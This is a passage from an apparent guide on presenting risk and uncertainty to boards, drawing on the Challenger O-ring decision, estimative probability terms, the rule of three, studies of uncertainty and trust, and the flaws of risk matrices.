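Mulloy's confidence had developed through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a gradual redefinition of anomalies as normal. People examine each anomaly, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next one against a looser standard. They can do this without breaking rules or ignoring evidence.

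The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. When the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded by 0.053 inches, NASA kept flying. In 1984, after more erosion, Thiokol calculated that a ring could erode by at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that it could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. Managers treated this margin of about 5 percent as grounds for accepting erosion on later flights. Then, in 1985, a nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Marshall blamed the leak test, raised the test pressure and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, he should also have doubted it for the field joints.

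In 1982 NASA officially stopped counting the secondary O-ring in a field joint as a dependable backup, because the joint bent under pressure. NASA then waived its rule requiring backups for such parts, and managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in almost all cases. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared continuing to fly after each narrow escape to playing Russian roulette.

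The engineers had taken part in this too. Boisjoly took one of his main charts unchanged from the August briefing at headquarters, and by his own account it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. To NASA's managers, the engineers seemed to be using familiar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. This explains Hardy's and Mulloy's surprise better than bad charts do, but not why Thiokol gave way, since the company's managers had the same history and had begun the evening by advising against the launch.

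### Who had to prove what

The side with the burden of proof must show either that a launch is safe or that it is unsafe. At NASA's readiness reviews, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he realised only several days later how completely the roles had switched. Boisjoly had noticed the switch during the call.

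Not everyone agreed. Hardy thought the discussion was like many earlier ones, and Mason said that NASA's comments had little effect on him. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, thought the call was much like a normal readiness review. But the Commission found the same reversal in the next morning's dispute over ice, when NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe. That dispute involved different people, which makes it less likely that Lund was just looking for an excuse.

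The burden of proof also explains why Thiokol's managers changed their minds, which the poor quality of the charts can't explain. The managers saw those charts and at first advised against launching, and Hardy said he would respect that advice. The charts were good enough to stop the launch as long as doubt counted against it. The managers then reversed their advice without any new flight data. According to Mason, the main new point in their private discussion was an old test in which rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, though Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the engineering.

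Once the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail, no analysis could have met that standard. If the chance of disaster was 13 percent, even the best possible forecast would have been that the launch would probably succeed. Feynman made a similar point to Boisjoly at the hearings. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

This makes the burden of proof the most convincing explanation of Thiokol's reversal, though the other factors contributed. Years of accepted damage made it seem reasonable to demand proof of danger. Better charts might have strengthened Lund's case against launching before he reversed his position. If Reinartz had told Aldrich about the dispute, there would have been one more chance to stop the launch.

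### A procedure for the presenter

1. **Show all the cases.** The presenter should list every flight, test or customer, including those where nothing went wrong, and say what she counted as damage. If she lacks some of the data, she should leave those cells visibly blank. A table of 24 flights with only two ring temperatures filled in would have shown NASA how little anyone knew, and someone at Kennedy might have been able to find some of the rest. Without the harmless cases, the audience can dismiss a real pattern by pointing to one exception.

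2. **Name the mechanism.** On the Challenger call, this meant saying that cold rubber springs back slowly, that the gap widens while it does, and that the secondary ring soon stops being a dependable backup. The presenter should give the evidence for each step and say which step is in dispute. Boisjoly and Thompson spent much of their effort on the effect of cold on the primary ring, while Mulloy's case depended on one ring being enough. If people keep repeating an objection that the presenter thinks she has answered, they are probably disputing a different step.

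3. **Say when conditions lie outside experience.** "No shuttle has flown with its O-rings below 53°F, and tomorrow's will be more than 20 degrees colder" was true, and nobody needed a regression to understand it. But a limit based on experience can look arbitrary. The flight at 53°F had the worst blow-by of all, so it was hardly proof that 53°F was safe. McDonald could see why NASA questioned that figure, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood anyone had qualified the motor. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the fuel and not to the seals. The presenter should therefore explain where each limit comes from, and mention the evidence against her, such as the test motors that Thiokol had fired with rings at 47–50°F without a leak.

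4. **State who must prove what.** The presenter should do this before showing any data, and ask the person chairing the meeting to confirm it. The standard has to be one that somebody could meet, because no one can prove that a launch is perfectly safe. On the Challenger call, it could have been "we launch only if someone can show that these joints seal at the forecast temperature." At the water-heater company, the board could agree before the tests that it will sell in hard-water areas only if the head of engineering shows that fewer than one valve in 20 sticks. The warning sign is a change in the questions, from "how do we know this works?" to "can you prove it will fail?" When that happens, the presenter should point out the change and ask who authorised it, before she tries to answer.

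## Stating probability and uncertainty

When someone on the Challenger call asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Analysts who can't quantify a concern often use a word such as "likely" or "possible" instead. People easily agree on such words, partly because each person can have a different number in mind.

### One phrase, many odds

In March 1951, American intelligence officials reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they meant. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the questioner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board what odds they had meant. Although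 they had all approved the wording, one had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

Kent and a colleague responded by defining a few standard terms. They began with eleven but settled on five because they decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave ordinary language a false precision. They also objected that many readers would ignore the definitions, and Kent conceded this point.

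Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. Organisations also define the same words differently. Kent accepted "virtually certain" as a synonym for "almost certain", which on his scale goes no higher than 99 percent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "virtually certain" only for probabilities above 99 percent. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that official word lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

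### Words with numbers beside them

The IPCC publishes a table defining the probability terms in its reports, such as "very likely". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the table is enough for readers to understand those terms as intended. In the study, 223 volunteers at an American university read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and moved a slider to the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table with a click. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

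| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Printing a numerical range in the sentence reduced the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's limits from 53 to 41 percent.

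That gain is modest. Even with a range below 10 percent on the screen, the median reader put "very unlikely" at 17 percent. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. To get enough negative examples, the researchers had changed "likely" to "unlikely" in four of them, which produced double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Writers should avoid double negatives when stating a probability.

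The misreading also occurs outside the United States. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples from 24 countries and again found that lay readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the wording was unlikely to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood it and none had seriously objected. But a lack of objections doesn't show that readers agree on what a term means, since nobody on Kent's board had objected to "serious possibility" either.

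In a board paper, it is usually best to give a word and a number together, such as "unlikely (10 to 20 percent)". The number fixes the meaning, and the word helps readers who are uncomfortable with percentages. Budescu and colleagues also suggest fitting the range to the evidence, so that one event might be "likely (66 to 85 percent)" and another "likely (80 to 90 percent)". A number alone is shorter, and readers can multiply it by a cost, but it may look more exact than it is. A word alone makes sense only when the writers have no number to give. Before sending a draft, the analyst can ask each writer to note privately what probability the key word stands for. If the answers range from 20 to 80 percent, the writers still need to settle their disagreement or report it.

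### A thousandfold gap

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management the lower ones. If management was right, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

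NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design errors that engineers had since fixed, and thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These rates were for a single rocket, and each shuttle had two boosters. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

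Engineers disagreed about the chance that the space shuttle's main engines would fail. Those at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000. A summary that gave only "the engineers' estimate" would have hidden a hundredfold disagreement.

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The guess could easily be wrong, but unlike "necessarily very close to 1.0", it lets a reader see which assumptions to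 challenge.

Managers also appealed to past success. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But 24 straight successes would have a 79 percent chance of happening if the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the engineers' figure, and would be almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000, management's figure. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as probable on management's figure as on the engineers', so it was hardly any reason to prefer management's.

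The damage on those flights was much better evidence. Officials had called the threefold margin on O-ring erosion a safety factor. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was designed to carry. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams weren't supposed to crack at all. NASA eventually lost two crews in 135 shuttle flights, or about one in 68, close to the engineers' estimate.

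### What a test with no failures can show

Analysts usually express the uncertainty in a measured rate as a 95 percent confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. When a test produces no failures, the lowest plausible rate is zero, so the useful part of the interval is its upper limit, which shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

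Suppose the true chance of failure is p on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

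p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 10 |

The shuttle's 24 safe flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 12 percent. To support management's figure of 1 in 100,000 in this way, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches. The rule also helps engineers plan a test. If the water-heater board wants to know that fewer than one valve in 20 sticks, the engineers have to test about 60 valves, not 30, and all of them have to open.

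The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Opening 300 valves without a failure in soft water puts no limit on the failure rate in hard water. Opening one valve 300 times isn't the same as testing 300 valves, because a fault may affect only some valves. The test must also be able to detect a failure. If the team fixes a fault, it can count only the trials after the fix. A single failure that the team can't explain away raises the upper bound for 300 trials from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

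An executive summary of 300 clean trials might state that "no failures were seen" or that "the rate is below 1%". "No failures were seen" is a finding, and it would be equally true after three trials. Like "passed all tests", it can sound like "safe". "The rate is below 1%" is an inference, which gives her a limit but sounds like a measurement. It omits the number of trials, the possibility that the team was lucky, and the assumption about real use. A better version would be:

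> We saw no failures in 300 trials. If the true failure rate were above 1 percent, we would get a result this good less than one time in twenty, so we are using 1 percent as our upper limit. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The limit applies only if customers use the product the way we tested it.

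The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. An opponent of the launch who tells the board to expect 10,000 failures misuses the result as badly as a supporter who tells it to expect none.

### How likely, and how good the evidence is

A confidence interval covers only random variation in the sample, not the possibility that the laboratory wore down the valves in the wrong way. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, distinguish between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the number itself, and analysts can often express it as a range. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number, and analysts usually express it as a list of caveats.

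A single word can blur the difference between how likely a harm is and how good the evidence is. "Low risk" might mean that analysts have good evidence that a harm is improbable, or that they looked briefly and found nothing. Kent illustrated the problem with an officer briefing on aerial photographs of an airfield. The officer said the airfield was "almost certainly" military, because he could see military aircraft and other telltale signs. He also said that the other country would "probably" lengthen the runways sooner or later, but he had almost no evidence for this except that it would be logical. A listener who heard only "probably" couldn't tell that he was mostly guessing.

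The report should therefore state the likelihood in one sentence and the quality of the evidence in another, with a reason:

> We are fairly confident that fewer than one valve in ten would stick after our ageing test in hard water, because none of the 30 we tested did. We have only weak evidence that the same limit applies in customers' homes, because we simulated ten years of wear in a laboratory and have never checked the result against valves from real homes. We would learn more from checking used valves of a similar design than from running another 30 laboratory tests.

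Knowing the main source of uncertainty also helps the board decide what to fund. More of the same tests will narrow the range if the main problem is a small sample, but if the tests are unrealistic, the narrower range may be centered on the wrong number.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many experts leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments. In one, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or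 lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, from 4.55 to 4.19.

In a trial on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Showing a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent alongside the headline figure of 3.9 percent made readers see the figure as less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in it or in the statisticians.

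Later studies had broadly similar results. Kerr and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague sentence about uncertainty reduced it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source.

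These experiments suggest that a writer who has a range should print it and not replace it with a general warning. They don't show that numbers are always better than words, because the vague sentence gave readers less information than the range did. A reader told that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower", but not by how much, has good reason to trust it less.

Another possible reason that ranges reduce trust so little is that readers don't take them in. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. Kerr and colleagues gave some British participants a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. These participants rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591. A presenter shouldn't assume that a calm board has understood the range,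 and should explain what the company would do if the true figure were at each end of it.

Readers may also differ in ways that the averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of environmental health risks in which between 25 and 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Dries, McDowell and colleagues proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025) that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what people already believe. But van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. If Dries, McDowell and colleagues are right, caveats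 on a good test result may annoy a director who favours a launch.

Nearly all the participants were members of the public reading about statistics, not executives who had to act on them. Executives can ask questions and will see how the analyst's earlier estimates turned out, so hiding uncertainty is probably riskier with them than with the public. It may also matter who admits the uncertainty or limits. In a study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students who read news articles about cancer research rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists themselves pointed out the limits of their work.

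Some loss of trust is appropriate when evidence is uncertain. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, people were less inclined to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 if they learned how uncertain the evidence was. The researchers considered this logical, since people have less reason to do something when its benefit is less certain. An analyst who discloses the uncertainty in her estimate has to accept that the board may give the estimate less weight.

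### Choosing the form of the number

A single best estimate is easy to remember and compare, and a budget needs one. A range matters most when its two ends would lead to different decisions. If only the range is given, each director can pick the end she prefers. In one of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues also found that a range reduced trust in the number only when it came without a central estimate. It is therefore safest to give both, as in "about 15 a year, and possibly as few as 2 or as many as 39".

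Percentages are convenient for rates above about 1 percent, but few people can picture 0.015 percent. "Fifteen in every 100,000 heaters a year" is easier to picture, and it forces the writer to state the population and the period. However, writers tend to change the denominator when they use frequencies. "1 in 25" and "1 in 200" take a moment to compare because the larger denominator means a smaller risk. "40 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000" avoid this problem by using the same denominator.

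Relative risk is one rate divided by another, and absolute risk gives the rates themselves. Suppose a cheaper valve would raise the number of burst tanks from one to two a year for every 100,000 heaters. Both "the valve doubles the risk" and "the valve adds one burst a year per 100,000 heaters" would be true. The doubling is useful to an engineer because it suggests that something about the valve affects whether tanks burst. The board needs the absolute figures because whether a doubling is acceptable may depend on how large the risk was to begin with. A paper that gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms ("halves the cost of repairs and adds only 0.001 percentage points of risk") was probably written to promote the proposal.

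### When no number is defensible

Sometimes analysts have no sound basis for a probability, for example when a hazard is new or depends on a rival's decision. Executives tend to resist hearing this. Kent described customers who asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to get a figure from someone who knew less. If an analyst gives in, other people will copy her number into their own papers and leave out her doubts.

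"We can't put a number on it" can be an excuse. NASA's managers preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probability, yet they claimed the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000. Before deciding not to give a number, the analyst should check whether she can give a limit, such as a rule-of-three bound, or the failure rate of similar products. If even that would be guesswork, she should say why, describe how bad the harm could be, and name the test or event that would allow an estimate.

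Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could give. It meant that the reader should have a plan in case the event happened. He warned that this would work only if analysts didn't dull their readers' attention with lists of trivial possibilities.

When his office had to supply figures anyway, it called them planning assumptions, not estimates. It once had to produce tables of how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts wrote the necessary warnings but worried that someone would separate the tables from the text, so they overprinted each table in red, telling readers not to use it for any purpose without the warnings.

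## Rating risks on a matrix or by colour

A risk committee may have to review sixty risks in one afternoon, most of which have no supporting test results. Many organisations summarise such a list in a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood band and impact band, usually in colours. When the grid has many risks plotted on it, people often call it a heat map.

### Bands, cells and colours

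The first step in building a risk matrix is to divide likelihood into bands. The UK government's National Risk Register, a public list of dangers facing the country, uses five. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists them as below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Each boundary is five times the previous one, so the bands cover both rare and common events.

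The next step is to divide impact into bands, which in a company are often sums of money. Then someone colours the cells. Green usually means that the risk is acceptable, yellow that managers should watch it and reduce it if they can, and red that they must act. A company might draw up this grid:

| Likelihood in the next year | 1: under £1m | 2: £1–10m | 3: £10–100m | 4: £100m–£1bn | 5: over £1bn |
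|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: above 25% | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: 5–25% | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 3: 1–5% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2: 0.2–1% | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 1: below 0.2% | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

Risk matrices vary a good deal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands to be words ("remote"), rough descriptions ("once per year on one site") or numerical ranges. Each cell can hold a word, a priority or a score, such as a number from 1 to 20.

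### Two risks in the wrong order

In the cell for a 5–25% probability and a £10–100 million loss, the expected loss can be anywhere from £0.5 million (5% of £10 million) to £25 million (25% of £100 million). A director who sees two red dots in that cell can't tell whether one risk is fifty times the other. This fault is called range compression, and it is worst in a band with no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* describes an oil-industry matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss would get the same rating as the Macondo well blowout, which cost BP roughly $50 billion.

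A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the company has a 4.9 percent chance of a factory fire that would cost £99 million, and a 5.1 percent chance that a supplier will fail and cost it £11 million. The expected loss is £4.85 million from the fire and £0.56 million from the supplier's failure. But the fire is yellow because its likelihood is just below the 5 percent boundary, while the supplier's failure is red. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a fire to a tenth of a percentage point, so the fire's colour depends largely on luck.

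A risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order even when neither is near a category boundary. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first fault loses 52.5 pounds a week, about five times as much as the second. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first would rate "medium" because each spill is negligible, while the second would rate "high".

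### Multiplying the ranks

Some users multiply a risk's likelihood and impact levels to get a score. Krisper objects that these numbers are only ranks, which show that one level is higher than another but not by how much. Their product has no defined meaning, and it can rank two risks in the wrong order. For example, a risk at likelihood level 1 and impact level 5 scores 5, and one at likelihood level 2 and impact level 3 scores 6. But if each level stands for five times the one below, the first risk is five times as large as the second.

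Adding the ranks would have put these two risks in the right order, because adding works when every level is the same multiple of the one below. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds them and claims that multiplying would give the same priorities, but this example shows that it might not.

The ranking can also depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst level on each scale. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose study of the oil industry JPT summarises, examined 30 papers that recommended matrices and showed one in use, and found that five gave the lowest numbers to the worst risks. If 1 is the best level and the two levels are multiplied, a rare catastrophe (1 and 5) scores 5 and a risk in the middle of both scales (3 and 3) scores 9, so the middling risk ranks higher. If the company numbers its levels from the other end, the scores are still 5 and 9, but a lower score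 now means a worse risk, so the catastrophe ranks higher.

Other users weight the ranks. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix in which an "almost certain" and "serious" event scores 3.8 and a "highly likely" and "catastrophic" one scores 4.0, though both cells are red. The scores are weighted sums, with 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence, although Wall describes them as products. He found no explanation for the weights. His main objection is that weights and colours express how much someone wants to avoid a bad outcome, so the decision-maker should set them. In many companies, the analyst who drew the matrix sets them instead.

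### Cox's two-by-two example

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously compare" only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. He also showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

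His simplest case is a grid with two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a high risk if it is high on both, a low risk if it is low on both, and a medium risk otherwise. The true size of a risk is its frequency multiplied by its severity.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the analysis starts by assuming frequency and severity are independent and every value is equally likely. Two hazards chosen at random then get the same rating 37.5 percent of the time, so the matrix can't rank them. In 12.5 percent of pairs, one is high and the other low, and the ranking is certain to be right. In the remaining half, one is medium and the other isn't, and the ranking is usually right but could be wrong. A calculation on the same assumptions shows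 that the matrix puts about 58 percent of all pairs in the right order and only about 5 percent in the wrong one. Cox's 10 percent therefore refers to pairs whose order the ratings guarantee, and doesn't mean that matrices get the other 90 percent wrong.

The matrix does much worse if severity rises as frequency falls. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give Cox's formula for this case:

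frequency = z − severity

Here z is a constant. If z is 0.75, three hazards might look like this:

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | True risk (frequency × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

All along the line, the hazards with the lowest rating are the largest risks, because the product of frequency and severity is greatest when the two are nearly equal, and with z at 0.75 those hazards fall in the "low" cell. Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

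Eight to Late overstates its result when it concludes that a random ranking beats a matrix whenever frequency and severity are negatively correlated. The outcome also depends on where the hazards lie on the grid. If z is 1.25, frequency still falls as severity rises, but the hazards whose frequency and severity are nearly equal now land in the "high" cell, and the matrix correctly ranks every pair with different ratings.

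Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Range compression was severe, since the true risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one that posed a larger risk. That error appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in their data. They concluded that the problem was limited in practice and that users shouldn't abandon matrices wholesale.

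The "true" risks they used also depended on judgment. They scored HIV as 1,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr virus, but 90 percent of donors carried Epstein-Barr and only one in a million carried HIV, so Epstein-Barr came out as a risk 900 times as large. Few hospital boards would accept that ranking. Expected harm is a reasonable standard for judging a matrix only if the severity scale reflects what the decision-maker cares about.

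Cox also set three conditions for a sensible colouring. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase in likelihood and impact must not take a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks must get the same colour as far as a grid allows. As Eight to Late explains, only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

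This means the worst possible event is green if it is in the lowest likelihood band. That is logical when impact has a maximum, as it does on Cox's scale from 0 to 1, but a company's losses may have no such limit. A 0.1 percent chance of losing £5 billion has an expected loss of £5 million, ten times that of some red risks in the grid above, and a loss that large could end the company. A board that wants rare disasters to stand out can colour them red, but it should then state that red doesn't always mean a high expected loss.

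### What people put in the grid

Cox's calculations assume that the hazards are in the right cells, but raters tend to crowd them into a few cells. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of risk scoring, in which 75 percent of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If raters did this independently on both axes, 56 percent of risks would fall in four of the 25 cells. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith et al., 2009) found evidence in industry matrices that raters pull likelihoods towards the middle of the scale and push consequences upwards.

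Raters also choose what counts as one risk. The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that users can't add up the ratings in a matrix, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. A manager can exploit this by splitting one risk into several. A £50 million loss with a 5.4 percent chance of happening is red in the company's grid, but if the manager lists its six possible causes separately, at 0.9 percent each, the grid shows six yellows.

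Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the bands and found that small changes could reorder the risks. But this didn't happen when higher numbers stood for worse consequences, as they did in most of the 30 papers, so the finding matters less in practice. More seriously, none of the papers gave enough figures for the researchers to calculate how far the matrix had distorted the risks. The researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. However, their evidence comes from papers that promote matrices and doesn't show that companies using matrices made bad decisions.

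### Do matrices help people understand?

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with a total of 2,699 members of the British public, recruited by a market research company. Participants saw one or two flood risks and answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks. For one question, they had to say which of two risks' likelihood had been reduced the most. To answer, they had to remember that the levels aren't evenly spaced, so a drop from level 4 to level 3 reduces likelihood far more than a drop from level 2 to level 1.

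In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. The average scores out of 18 were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square-celled one, 7.8 for the logarithmic one and 7.2 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

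The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square cells and tested two ways of numbering the levels. Some participants saw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, called geometric labels because each is a fixed multiple of the last. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the key explaining the levels was separate or part of the matrix or text.

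| What participants saw | Average score with labels 1 to 5 | Average score with labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard matrix, key on the axes | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Logarithmic matrix, separate key | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Logarithmic matrix, key on the axes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Text, separate key | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text, key in the text | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Geometric labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could answer by reading the labels. But the gain remained large when the researchers left those questions out. Scores fell very slightly on simpler questions, such as what the likelihood of risk A was.

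The picture itself mattered much less. When people had geometric labels and a separate key, they did about as well with plain text as with a matrix. The researchers' Winton Centre leaflet, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, reports 7 right answers out of 18 with the usual design and 11 with the redesign, which combines geometric labels with growing cells. Most of that improvement came from the labels, since people scored nearly as well using a standard matrix with the same labels and the key on its axes. The 2020 National Risk Register used the redesigned shape.

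Executives might do better than these participants, because they see matrices more often and can ask questions. In the second experiment, people who were used to matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so a company that changes its labels should explain the new ones first. Participants saw no more than two risks at a time, so the experiments didn't test whether a matrix helps someone sort sixty risks.

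### The case for keeping them

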